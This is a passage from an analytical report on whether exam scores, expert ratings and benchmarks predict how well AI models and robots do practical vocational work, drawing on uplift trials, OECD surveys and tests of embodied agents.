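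Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. They suggest that a new trial with more advanced models could find a larger benefit. This is plausible, but while better plans would let more novices start the lab work, more than half of those with a workable plan still did not succeed at it. No trial of comparable size with 2026 models seems to exist yet. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent models have improved mainly on the hard ones. Written tests can't show whether those gains help a novice in the lab, so finding out would take another experiment with people.

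### An assistant that watches the work

The novices in the laboratory had to notice a problem before they could ask about it, but an assistant with a camera could detect it for them. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one built around a headset that films what the wearer sees, displays instructions and speaks. If the wearer skips a step or takes too long, the assistant starts a conversation to check whether something has gone wrong.

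Twelve university students and postgraduates each did four tasks: making tea, making rolled sandwiches, making a dessert quesadilla, and applying a tourniquet. They did each task three times, once with only a short description of the goal, once with written step-by-step instructions and once with the headset. The order varied between people. Since people improve with practice, the first attempts give the cleanest comparison:

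| First attempt with | Completed the task | Steps with an error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 20% | 39% | 106 seconds |
| Written instructions | 29% | 18% | 144 seconds |
| Headset assistant | 70% | 16% | 187 seconds |

The success rate with the headset is more than twice that with written instructions, although the error rates per step are nearly equal. Perhaps the assistant caught the few errors that would have ruined the task, as its alarm for skipped steps was meant to do. The difference could also be due to chance. Twelve people and four tasks allow 48 first attempts, or about 16 for each kind of help if divided evenly, so a few sessions could change these percentages a lot. The low success rate for people who knew only the goal is less surprising than it looks, because someone who has never seen the recipe can make a decent sandwich that does not match it.

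People who used the headset first completed 67% of their later attempts when given only the goal, compared with 50% for people who started with written instructions. Bellos and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant is good for teaching. Users rated it only about 3 out of 5 overall and 2.67 for the relevance of its replies.

The language model did little of the teaching, however. The researchers had prepared a library of steps, and the model put these into natural language and sorted the users' spoken replies. A small image classifier trained on these tasks recognised which step a person was on more accurately than a general method that combined image descriptions with a language model. The headset would probably have helped just as much if the language model had known nothing about tourniquets, so a medical exam score would not have indicated the headset's value. An assistant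 that had to devise the steps itself and judge an unfamiliar scene would depend much more on its model's knowledge, and would be a better test of how useful that knowledge is.

### What a pair's result says about the model

Trials like these compare the model with whatever help the control group had. More than half of the laboratory's control group used the internet to learn to grow cells, so on that task even perfect advice could have added at most 45 percentage points. A model may teach a skill very well and still do no better than a good set of videos. Judging whether its advice is sufficient requires the success rate of the people who used it and a standard for comparison, such as the success rate of novices working beside an experienced technician.

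To learn whether exam scores predict useful advice, researchers would have to give different people models with different scores and have them all do the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot for computer work, shows how this can be done. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The same comparison in a workshop, using half a dozen models with a range of scores on the machinists' written exam, would be a far more direct test of the exam's value for choosing an adviser than any comparison between benchmarks.

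It would also help to have an experienced technician follow the advice that a model gave to a novice who failed. If the technician succeeded without departing from the advice, it was probably adequate and the novice carried it out badly. If the technician also failed, the advice is the most likely cause. The technician would have to follow the instructions literally, which is difficult for someone with experience.

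A good result is also hard to interpret, because people make up for what instructions leave out. If a machinist drills a perfect hole at the speed a model recommended, the machinist supplied the clamping and the feel for the drill, and the model may have mentioned neither. Even a novice knows to stop when something starts to smoke. If a beginner drilled fifty good holes on the model's advice, the trial would show that the model can teach drilling to someone who already has eyes, hands and a lifetime of handling objects.

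In the headset study, written instructions cut the share of steps with an error from 39% to 18%, but people still had to apply the tourniquet themselves. A language model is a far more capable adviser than a sheet of paper because it can answer questions and adapt its advice, yet in these trials it too contributed only information. An employer who wants a machine to do the work without a person needs evidence from robots, whose controllers need a source for every grip, force and correction.

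## Expert ratings of machines on the practical parts of vocational exams

Few robots could attempt a nurse's or a cosmetologist's practical exam, but researchers can ask experts whether a machine would pass. Experts can rate any task that somebody can describe, including tasks no machine has tried. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collected such ratings twice in 2022.

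### Why the OECD used exam tasks

The OECD had previously asked experts how well AI would do on literacy and numeracy tests. Staneva and colleagues explain that the experts' answers diverged because they did not know how general the system was supposed to be. A program built for one type of question might do well on that type and fail on others.

People who do well on a general ability test are more likely to solve complex problems at work, but Staneva and colleagues argue that this link may not hold for machines. They preferred tasks from vocational exams because those tasks matter in their own right. If a machine can give a manicure, it can do part of a cosmetologist's job, regardless of how it scores on puzzles.

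They accept the drawback that success on one such task is weak evidence of success on another. A manicure takes sight, planning and a steady grip at once, but a machine that manages it may still be unable to curl hair. In Kane's terms, exam tasks shorten the extrapolation to the job but do little to support generalisation to other tasks.

Exams also cover some kinds of work poorly. Entry exams are less common in agriculture, sales, management and elementary occupations. In a review of German vocational assessment that Staneva and colleagues cite, 60% of the instruments targeted occupation-specific skills and only 9% social skills such as communication. The experts later pointed out that dealing with people is a critical part of nursing and cosmetology.

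### Thirteen tasks and twelve experts

The OECD took 13 tasks from German and US exams:

| Occupation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Metalworker | Make an assembly to specification and measure its parts (Germany); weld a T-joint in aluminium (US) |
| Cosmetologist | Chemical waving (US); full manicure with hand massage (US) |
| Office assistant | Analyse complaints in spreadsheets (Germany); e-mail the findings to a manager (Germany); create a flyer (US) |
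| Dental assistant | Fill in a table of tooth groups (Germany); name two ways to do a sensitivity test (Germany); prepare instruments for sterilisation (US) |
| Nurse | Move a stroke patient with one-sided paralysis from bed to wheelchair and back (US) |
| Product designer | Draw modifications to a kitchen tool (Germany); create a 3D solid model (US) |

Kalamova describes both studies in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. Twelve computer scientists, four of them robotics specialists, had a week in July 2022 to complete an online survey. They rated their confidence that AI could carry out each task as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, or answered "don't know". A week later, they discussed the results for three hours with two industrial psychologists.

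The instructions favoured the machines. Experts could count any technique that researchers had demonstrated, even if nobody used it commercially, and could allow for reasonable advance preparation. They were told to judge only the final result, so a machine could work differently from a person and receive its materials in a more convenient form. The ratings therefore concern what was technically possible in 2022, including techniques that a salon or hospital could not have bought.

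Experts' mean confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across tasks. They rated the dental assistant's tasks notably high, which Kalamova attributes to AI's strength at retrieving information. They gave much lower ratings to tasks that required precise hand movements or advanced reasoning. Chemical waving, in which a cosmetologist winds hair around rods and treats it so that it stays curled, received an average of 19%, and the manicure received 35%.

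A rating of 35% doesn't mean that a machine would succeed in 35% of attempts. That average could come from twelve people who all thought success fairly unlikely, or from four who were certain that a machine could do the task and eight who were certain that it couldn't. The manicure was one of four tasks on which the experts disagreed, along with the aluminium weld, the 3D model and one of the office tasks, apparently the spreadsheet analysis.

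On the other nine tasks, Kalamova reports a full consensus, but her rule for this was lenient. She counted 0% and 25% as "no" and 75% and 100% as "yes", and required only seven matching answers out of 12, so up to five experts could dissent. If every expert had tossed a coin between yes and no, they would have reached a "consensus" 77% of the time, or on about ten of the 13 tasks. If they had picked one of the five percentages at random, they would have reached it on about four. The actual answers were clearly not random, because random answers would hardly ever average 10% or 92%.

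By this rule, the experts thought that AI could fully carry out four tasks but could not yet fully carry out five. Chemical waving must be among the five, since seven "yes" answers would have raised its average to at least 44%.

The experts also differed in overall optimism. Averaged over the same 13 tasks, the most sceptical expert's confidence was 30% and the most confident expert's was 73%, while the other ten fell between 40% and 60%. The four robotics specialists were more confident on average, although Kalamova warns that the group is too small to attribute this to their expertise. Averaging the 12 answers cancels out much of this variation, but it can't remove mistakes that all 12 share, and several of these computer scientists admitted that they knew little about metalwork or cosmetology.

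### Which steps the experts thought were hard

In the survey, experts also judged which steps of each task AI could do independently. In cosmetology, most thought a machine could select the right materials and keep the workstation clean, but fewer than five of the 12 thought it could place the rods correctly in a person's hair. Deburring a metal part (removing the sharp edges left by cutting) was also among the hardest steps.

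The experts' reasons for their ratings are more informative than the percentages. They noted that hair is flexible and therefore hard for a robot to handle, and that a robot that touches a person's head has to be safe. They expected robots to do better with fixed objects that are easy to grasp and don't require much precision. They also expected robots to do better in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings, than in homes. Time pressure concerned them too, even for welding.

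Both groups of experts considered the physical side of a manicure feasible, but the average rating for the whole task was 35%. The two answers are compatible because, as the experts noted in their discussion, small errors can accumulate over a sequence of steps and spoil the result. A written question can ask about any single step of a task, even though a client wants all of them done.

### Short descriptions and high ratings

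Most of the tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones, possibly because a short description leaves out the difficulties. The product designer's second task asked for a 3D solid model without specifying the object, so one expert could imagine a cup and another a car. The task of modifying a kitchen tool came with detailed instructions and looked harder.

But the tasks with short descriptions may really have been easier. The manicure had a shorter description than chemical waving, but it probably also requires less dexterity and raises fewer safety concerns. Kalamova leaves the question open. A future study could settle it by giving half of the experts a short description of a task and the other half a long description of the same task.

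Vague task descriptions may also explain some of the disagreement, since the manicure and the 3D model both had brief descriptions and the experts disagreed about both. If they had different things in mind, their ratings could differ even if they agreed about what AI can do. Even the long description of chemical waving did not mention hair type, which affects how long the product has to stay on.

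It was also unclear what sort of machine the experts should imagine. A robot designed for one task may do it well but cost far more than a worker, while a general-purpose robot may need special training for the same task. The OECD did not explain how to treat hardware either. If an expert believed that the software was ready but the robot hand was not, they had to express both judgements in one percentage.

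### The second survey

In September 2022, the OECD tried to fix some of these problems. It added videos and a revised job analysis for each task, and dropped four tasks that were purely written or had too little description. For each of the remaining nine, it selected the relevant capabilities, such as fine motor skills, navigation and logical reasoning, from 18 categories devised by the consulting firm McKinsey. Experts then rated each capability separately, giving AI's current level and the level a person would need for the task.

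The OECD then calculated, for each expert and task,

score = capabilities on which AI meets the human requirement / capabilities rated

and averaged the scores over the experts. This treats every capability as equally important. Suppose that curling hair requires sight, planning, mobility and fine motor control, and a robot meets the requirement on all but the last. It scores 75%, although it can't place a single rod. Kalamova acknowledges that meeting most of the requirements may not be enough. The new scores also agreed with the July ratings for some tasks and moved away from them for others.

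The experts welcomed the comparison between AI and job requirements but found the survey confusing. For example, the scale for generating language used web search results as an illustration, which have more to do with finding information than with writing. References to quartiles on the scales didn't match the "human-level" benchmark. Some experts could not tell whether they were rating AI's dexterity in general or in the particular task. Many answered "don't know", and those answers were excluded from the calculation.

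The videos helped experts understand unfamiliar work, but several said the videos mainly confirmed what they already knew. One of their better suggestions was to pair each AI expert with someone from the occupation. For example, a cosmetologist could explain what goes wrong with fine hair, and the AI expert could judge whether a robot could handle it.

### From exam tasks to capability scales

The OECD concluded that complex work tasks were too difficult to rate directly and looked for other uses for them. It turned to describing machines by broad abilities, an approach it had earlier avoided. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two reasons: the economy contains thousands of work tasks but relatively few basic abilities, and a single task usually requires several abilities that technology may affect differently.

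The result was the AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD released in June 2025 in a trial version. They consist of nine scales with five levels each, from problems that AI solved long ago to full human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed them, and 25 researchers reviewed them. Two of the scales are especially relevant to manual work. OECD illustrates their levels with tasks such as these:

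| Level | Manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move cereal boxes from pre-taught positions into cases | Vacuum a floor |
| 2 | Pick up toy blocks from a table and put them in a container | Carry medical supplies; pick fruit |
| 3 | Set a table for a meal | Help assemble furniture |
| 4 | Unload a dishwasher | Cook with whatever ingredients are available |
| 5 | Help someone get dressed | Assist a person with disabilities at home |

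The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates machines at level 2 on both of these scales, as well as on social interaction, problem solving, and metacognition and critical thinking. It rates them at level 3 on vision, language, creativity, and knowledge, learning and memory. All nine ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024.

A level 2 robot can handle some pliable materials and objects placed at random within a small area, but it has trouble with elastic materials and with turning an object to a precise angle. Judging by these descriptions, chemical waving would need at least level 4, which covers non-rigid objects and accurate placement. The manipulation ratings thus fit the doubts the experts expressed in 2022.

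The OECD deliberately put what AI had achieved on the lower of its five levels and what it had not on the upper ones, so all current ratings ended up at 2 or 3. Level 2 therefore doesn't mean 40% of human ability. The ratings also describe the best systems in each field. The manipulation rating may come from a factory arm and the vision rating from a self-driving car's camera system, and there may be no machine on the market that combines the two.

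Ratings of machines still rely heavily on expert judgement, particularly for physical abilities. For manipulation, the OECD found only 11 suitable benchmark tasks, and no benchmark fully covered levels 4 and 5. For robotic intelligence, it relied on published research, workshops and interviews. The evidence for vision was better because the scale's developers could examine 120 working applications.

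### The mapping to occupations

OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* set out a plan in 2025 to connect the scales to jobs. People who know an occupation would judge what level it needs on each scale, and software would extend these judgements to all of O*NET, a US database of about 900 occupations. Using teaching as an example, the chapter suggests that adapting lessons to different pupils takes level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. The comparison therefore relies on opinions about both machines and jobs.

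In May 2026, the OECD introduced an AI Capability Gap index, on which a low value means that AI is close to having the abilities an occupation requires (OECD, 2026). According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026), the gap is 0.8 for office and administrative support, 2.0 for production, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social services.

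Legal work has one of the largest gaps, although GPT-4 had passed a US law licensing exam by 2023. The OECD's index includes abilities that a written exam barely tests, such as social interaction. This makes it a useful corrective to the exam result, but it relies on expert judgement rather than a test of legal work.

The low figure for production is more surprising, because in the US classification this group includes machinists and welders, and the 2022 experts had serious doubts about parts of metalwork. The group also includes many repetitive jobs in controlled factories, which may lower its average. As with the scores from the second survey, a single number for nine abilities can also obscure the result for the ability that matters.

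Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* emphasises that the index measures potential exposure and does not predict job losses. It also reports larger gaps for occupations that rely more on non-standardised physical activity. InvestmentNews adds that a rise of one level in AI's cognitive abilities would extend high exposure to computer, mathematical and financial occupations. A small change in the ratings would therefore greatly change the results, and the cognitive ratings date from November 2024, which is already very old for this field.

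### What machines have done since

The experts' 2022 ratings of language tasks became outdated fastest. They completed both surveys before ChatGPT launched, and they considered writing concisely and appropriately for the reader a moderate challenge. In follow-up meetings, they agreed that ChatGPT had overcome some of the difficulties they had identified. They had also disagreed about the office work. By 2026, GPT-5.5 was scoring 82 out of 100 on the Excel tasks in China's computer exam. But the experts' doubts about the product designer's tasks still seem reasonable, because the same model produced a crude and misshapen 3D bathroom for a freelance project.

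Premium Beauty News' *10Beauty raises USD 23.5 million to expand robotic manicures* describes a US company's device that removes old polish, shapes the nails, treats the cuticles, applies colour and dries it. De la Torre (2026), in *El robot que retira el esmalte, lima y pinta las uñas*, reports that the device does almost the whole manicure without human intervention and that the company is preparing to bring it to 850 salons.

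This is a big advance on the doubtful 35% of 2022, but it doesn't amount to passing the exam. The US exam also requires a hand massage, which Premium Beauty News doesn't list among the steps, and an examiner would want to see how often the machine smudges a nail or cuts someone. The device also can't curl hair, so a salon that offers manicures and curling would still need a cosmetologist.

Homes remain difficult for robots, as the experts expected. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) reports that Chinese robots have impressed audiences with their dancing, but that their performance in real-life settings is still limited. Robots can repeat the same dance every time, but in a living room they usually have to deal with changing conditions.

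None of this shows whether the experts were right in 2022, because they were rating the techniques of that year. Even if a machine gives manicures in 2026, a "no" four years earlier could have been correct or mistaken. To check the rating, somebody would have had to build the best machine that 2022 technology allowed.

Forecasters usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, the average over all tasks of

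(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the 35% for the manicure is read as a probability, it would add 0.42 to the total if a machine could have done the task and 0.12 if it couldn't. For most of the physical tasks, nobody knows o, so there is no way to calculate the score.

Expert judgments can prove badly wrong when checked against outcomes. In the laboratory trial with novices, experts and forecasters expected about five times as many participants with language models to complete the core tasks as actually did. They were different experts from the OECD's panel and answered a different question, but they had a much more precise description of the task than the panel had of the manicure.

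The OECD could estimate how far to trust such ratings by mixing in tasks that robots have already attempted in unpublished tests. If experts gave high ratings to the tasks the robots completed and low ratings to those the robots failed, the experts' ratings of the untested tasks would deserve more weight.

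## Tests of embodied agents

Researchers can hand a robot a towel and watch what it does, instead of relying on experts' estimates. By October 2026, researchers had let general-purpose language models control robot arms, wheeled robots and a humanoid, and had counted the successes. They also run many cheaper tests in which the model moves a simulated body or only answers questions about one. The less of the body's work the model has to do, the more the test resembles a written exam.

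### Why a manual skill needs a body

When a plug catches on the edge of a socket, a person feels resistance on one side and shifts the plug slightly until it slides in. The right correction depends on where the plug caught, so nobody can write it down beforehand. Testing this skill requires a candidate that can sense the resistance and respond to it.

An embodied agent also has to respond in time. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra as a robot controller. In a simulated kitchen, the model took eight seconds to decide to turn off a burner, a delay that would not lower its score on a written exam. The drill in the machinist's task advances about two millimetres a second, so in that time it would cut another 16 millimetres into a 20-millimetre plate.

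Manual work results in an object or a treated patient that an examiner can inspect. The examiner can check a hole with a gauge or see whether a patient is sitting securely, and may notice damage that the scoring sheet doesn't list. A simulator records only what its programmers modelled. In a cooking task from the simulated benchmark BEHAVIOR-1K, bacon counts as cooked once it has been hot enough, so burned bacon also passes.

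### The layers of a robot

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes how robots that use a language model usually divide the work between layers. The language model plans by turning a request such as "clear the table" into steps, choosing the next one and judging when that step is finished. A movement layer then turns each step into gripper positions or joint angles, which the robot's electronics convert into commands for the motors.

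Both layers depend on perception. The planner has to recognise which object is the cup, while the movement layer has to locate the handle precisely enough to grip it. Most planners are therefore vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

A vision-language-action model usually serves as the movement layer. Developers often build one by training a vision-language model further on recordings of robots at work, many of them made while people steered the robots by remote control. Such a model can also do a short task without a separate planner. A humanoid needs an even faster controller underneath to keep it upright while the other layers work.

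An exam score is at most evidence about the planner. Sharrock and colleagues note that robot makers were using quite small language models for planning. Figure, for example, used one with seven billion parameters, partly because small models respond faster. The researchers infer that the movement layer limited demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher or folding clothes. If so, a planner with better exam results would have made little difference to these demonstrations.

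### Questions about embodied situations

Some tests of embodied abilities involve no body. *BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has 4,469 questions with images and videos on 14 skills, such as pointing to the handle of a tap or predicting the next action in a task. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 52%. Five volunteers scored 89.4% on a smaller set with 40 questions per skill.

One part of the benchmark follows 35 household tasks from start to finish, with a question about each step, and gives credit only if every answer is right. This is stricter than an ordinary exam, but the steps are already recorded, so a wrong answer doesn't change what comes next. If a model gives the wrong location for the sink, the next question still starts from the right place, whereas a robot that made the same mistake would be in the wrong part of the room.

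Qi and colleagues also examined the errors of an older model, GPT-4o. About 55% came from misperceiving the scene and 22% from faulty reasoning, with the rest mixed or of other kinds. Text-only exam questions avoid most perception errors.

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *RoboBench*, made a similar test from 6,092 questions, drawing mainly on recordings of real robots. They tested 18 models and a group of people, and had GPT-5.4 take the test a second time without the images. The scores are out of 100:

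| Type of question | GPT-5.4 without images | GPT-5.4 | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the scene | 27.1 | 56.2 | 67.3 | 74.3 |
| Writing a long plan | 73.7 | 70.9 | 79.3 | 54.5 |
| Choosing where to grip, move or stand | 25.6 | 46.4 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Explaining what went wrong | 22.3 | 46.2 | 53.0 | 64.0 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that general knowledge is not enough for their benchmark. Most of their results support this, except those for long plans, which make up about a third of the questions. GPT-5.4 planned slightly better without images of the room than with them, presumably because a plan for putting an apple in a drawer is much the same in most kitchens. It also planned much better than people did. Images helped with indirect requests such as "I'm thirsty", where GPT-5.4 scored 50.8 with them and 38.5 without.

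The low human score on planning may reflect the scoring method rather than an inability to plan such tasks. The scoring compares each step with a reference plan and requires the action, object and details to match, so a person who wrote a sensible plan in other terms may have lost points.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether models that answer better also act better. They gave several freely available models a little extra training to turn them into vision-language-action models, then had them control simulated robot arms. Scores on questions about objects correlated 0.88 with success on one set of tasks. On another set, the best predictor was the score for choosing where to grip and how to move, with a correlation of 0.68.

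The same models both answered questions and acted, a comparison that examination benchmarks lack. But there were few models. With eight models, for example, a correlation of 0.68 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.94. The questions that predicted success were also about seeing and gripping, which a text-only vocational exam hardly tests. And because every model received robot training before it acted, the result helps developers choose a model to build a robot controller from, but does not show that a model with good answers can control a robot without that training.

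### Simulated bodies

In many simulators, the agent chooses from ready-made commands and the simulator carries them out. Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, give "teleport to the desk" as an example, and say that EmbodiedBench, a widely used set of 1,128 simulated tasks, relies on high-level commands for its more complex tasks. Success on such tasks therefore shows that the model can put steps in a workable order and react when the situation changes, but the tasks leave out most of the difficulty of carrying out those steps.

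Peng and colleagues built a benchmark in which the model has to specify each movement, such as "move ahead 0.5 metres" or "turn right 30 degrees". It has 1,085 tasks in simulated homes. Human experts reviewed the tasks that a test model had always failed and removed the impossible ones. OpenAI's o3 did best of 15 models on all three types of complex task. It answered 52.4% of questions that required exploring a room, put 38.3% of objects where they belonged, and approached an object and centred its view on it in 34.6% of cases.

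In a separate test of planning, the researchers replaced the small movements with navigation commands. Most of the commercial models then succeeded more than half the time, so the complex tasks exposed weaknesses that a planning test would have missed. For example, Claude 4 Opus put 36.3% of objects in the right place but centred its view on only 4.6% of targets. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. Even in this benchmark, picking something up is a single command, so no model had to control its grip.

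*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a complete simulated human body. The model sees through the body's eyes and chooses a skill every half second, such as walking, turning or sitting, along with a distance, angle or height. Another program produces the movement. Walls block the body and it can knock over furniture, but it never loses its balance. Siyao and colleagues designed it this way so that a failure would reflect a bad decision instead of a fall.

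The task is to find a piece of furniture or another object, go to it, and sit on it if it is a bed, couch or toilet. Google's Gemini 3.1 did best of nine models. It found the target in 64.9% of 1,218 attempts and stopped within 20 centimetres of it in 42.4%. It succeeded in 16.8% of the 597 attempts that called for sitting. GPT-5.5, which had done well on the Excel tasks of China's computer exam, succeeded in 3.4% of them.

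Across all nine models, 71% of the attempts that reached a seat still failed. In more than half of these failures, the body sat down where there was no seat. Siyao and colleagues acknowledge that the interface is part of the problem. The model receives pictures and text but no information about touch or the position of its limbs, while a person backing up to a chair can feel it against their legs. Better sensors might therefore raise the score even if the model's reasoning did not improve.

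### Real robots

Sharrock and colleagues chose a robot simple enough to need no vision-language-action model. It has wheels, a camera and a map, but no arms. The language model can make it drive, turn, take a photograph, go to a point on the map or send a message. The robot's job is to help deliver butter in an office, and the researchers divided this job into five smaller tasks and one complete delivery.

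The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, and GPT-5 averaged 30%. Three people who steered the same robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or layout in advance, averaged 95%. This human baseline is unusually good because it shows that the robot could do the job with a better planner.

However, each model attempted each task only five times, and two successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 5% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of five attempts at a route that required several short moves, but the researchers attributed this to luck. After repeated failures, the robot had drifted around a corner and ended up close enough to finish.

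The models did worst on tasks that needed no dexterity. When the recipient had left the marked place, every person tested noticed and asked where the recipient had gone, but no model did so in any attempt. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove off six seconds later, before anyone could take it. Hospital porters and waiters learn on the job to avoid such mistakes, which a written exam would rarely cover.

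A year later, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested the model's control of eight robots, including arms, wheeled machines and a humanoid. The model had no training for these robots and saw no demonstrations. People gave it written information about each robot, sometimes including where to grip an object. Most attempts could last up to an hour, and a person judged the physical result.

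| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Picking up and dropping an object with a humanoid | 2 of 3 |
| Folding cloth with one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Finding things with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

The first result is impressive for a general-purpose model. With 17 successes in 18 attempts, its success rate on tasks like these is probably at least 73%, even allowing for chance. But the model failed all 11 attempts at plug insertion, which is closer to skilled trades because they often involve fitting parts with little clearance. Its true success rate on that task could still be as high as about 24%, so it may not be completely incapable of it.

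The model also found a solution that few human demonstrations would have taught it. The task was to put a flower into a vase, but the flower blocked the view from the camera on the arm holding it, hiding the mouth of the vase. The model failed with a one-armed robot, but with a two-armed robot it moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, and then inserted the flower. Good reasoning can thus make up for some of a robot's physical limits, provided the robot has another way to see.

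The attempts were very slow. The humanoid spent about 90% of each run waiting for the model's next decision, and one attempt at handling an object took over an hour. Another robot overheated in both of its attempts to collect flowers. Speed matters much less in simulators, which usually pause while the model computes. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, the normal limit allows 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but the model computed for an average of 55 minutes.

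GPT-6-Astra completed 81.9% of the RoboDojo tasks and 87.3% of those on a benchmark for robot hands when it could study demonstrations beforehand and make up to ten times the usual number of moves. On RoboDojo, the extra moves alone roughly tripled its success rate, because the model could detect mistakes and try again.

The researchers also built a simulated apartment in which time keeps running while the model thinks. They gave the model everyday requests, such as making breakfast, without demonstrations. It left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit. It kept pushing a tap handle that it should have turned, and the sink overflowed. The egg on the burner charred. These are a few selected episodes and don't give a failure rate, but they show mistakes that many tests would miss. For example, the refrigerator was closed by the end, so a check of the final state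 would not have shown that the model had left it open.

### Ten steps in a row

Most jobs require many steps, and small error rates add up quickly. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, failures are independent and the robot repairs none of them, then

P(whole task) = pⁿ

If a robot has an independent 90% chance of success on each step, it will complete a ten-step task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To complete the whole task 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99% on each step.

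Repairs improve the odds. Suppose that half of all failed steps leave the work in a state where the robot can try again, and that it tries once, with the same 90% chance. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945

and the whole task succeeds 57% of the time. A robot has to notice the failure first, though. In one RoboDojo task, GPT-6-Astra saw a mug's handle overlap with a peg in the camera image and took this as proof that the mug was hanging there. The mug ended up on the table. In another, it knocked over a cup and poured the liquid out, which no second attempt could undo.

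A completed step can also be undone. GPT-6-Astra hung a pair of headphones on their stand, then went back to adjust one earcup and pulled them off. The formula assumes that finished steps stay finished, so it overestimates the chance of success on tasks like this one.

Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can also be too pessimistic, because failures often have a common cause. If a badly placed camera ruins every step on one day in ten and everything works on the other nine, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and so does the whole task. To learn how often a robot completes a long task, researchers therefore have to test it on the whole task. Gemini 2.5 Pro never noticed an absent recipient, so multiplying its scores on the five smaller butter tasks gives zero. Yet it completed the full delivery in two of five attempts, partly because that test had no limit on how far the robot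 could travel in one move.

### Which part deserves the credit or the blame

If a robot drops a glass, the planner may have chosen the wrong grip, the movement layer may have failed to carry out the right one, or the gripper may be worn. Watching a recording often doesn't show which. When Luo and colleagues asked people to identify robots' errors, the participants scored 47.3 on errors in carrying out a movement and 80.7 on errors in a plan.

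A success is equally hard to assign. The team testing GPT-6-Astra connected it in several ways to the same simulated robots, in some cases together with a vision-language-action model called π0.5. The success rates on RoboDojo, with the normal limit on moves, were as follows:

| Who controls the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra sets goals and π0.5 moves | 5.8% |
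| GPT-6-Astra sets joint angles | 9.7% |
| GPT-6-Astra sets gripper positions | 15.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra corrects π0.5's proposed moves, four at a time | 25.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra studies demonstrations, then corrects π0.5's moves | 54.2% |

GPT-6-Astra would get the same written exam score in all five arrangements that include it, but its success rate on these tasks varies ninefold, so no single number could describe how well it controls a robot. Knowledge that people supply can also later look like the model's own. With one pair of robot hands, GPT-6-Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object. After a person supplied ready-made grasping routines, it succeeded three times out of three.

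Researchers can narrow down the cause of a failure by changing one part at a time. Sharrock and colleagues kept the robot and replaced the model with a person, which ruled out the wheels and the camera as the main problem. The same method would work for plug insertion. If a skilled person could insert the plug using only the robot's cameras and gripper, the fault would lie in the software. If nobody could, researchers could learn little about GPT-6-Astra from the 11 failures.

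Another way to isolate the model's decisions is to remove part of the body's work, as Siyao and colleagues did with balance. But a score for decisions can still depend heavily on the software around the model. Their system includes a checker that asks the model separately whether each proposed step is safe and sensible, and may replace the step. In a trial of 100 attempts, removing the checker cut the share of targets that an open model reached from 27% to 2%.

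A robot may drill perfect holes because of the demonstrations used to train its movement layer, whatever its planner scored on the exam. An employer who buys the complete robot may not care which part is responsible, but the distinction matters for interpreting exam scores. Separating the planner's contribution from the movement layer's would require comparing planners with different exam scores in the same robot.

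### Robots with certificates

In China, some robots already receive certificates for particular jobs. *首批30名“新生”分科实训，持证上岗* (窦, 2026) describes a robot school in Hangzhou that took in 30 machines. The school checks each robot's hardware and software, then trains it in one of four tracks modelled on human vocational education. An outside body assesses the robot before it receives a certificate with a skill level.

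曹 and 吴 (2026), in *杭州机器人学校首批“学生”毕业*, report that the first four robots graduated from a robot school in Hangzhou in September 2026. Their autonomy was graded from L1 (mostly remote control) to L5 (full autonomy). Two tour guides reached L3 and a piano player reached L2. An inspection robot reached L4 and went to a Nestlé factory in Tianjin to check equipment and gauges. A member of the school's staff said that an industrial robot can graduate if it makes its own decisions and works at least as well as a person.

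That is a sensible standard, but the public part of the exam hardly tested it. *四台机器人赋码上岗* (何 and 曹, 2026) reports that the piano robot played a medley of five songs, the guides answered questions, and the inspection robot walked a catwalk for 30 seconds before demonstrating an inspection. Neither report gives the number of trials or the share of faults that the inspection robot missed, both of which a factory would need to know before relying on the certificate.

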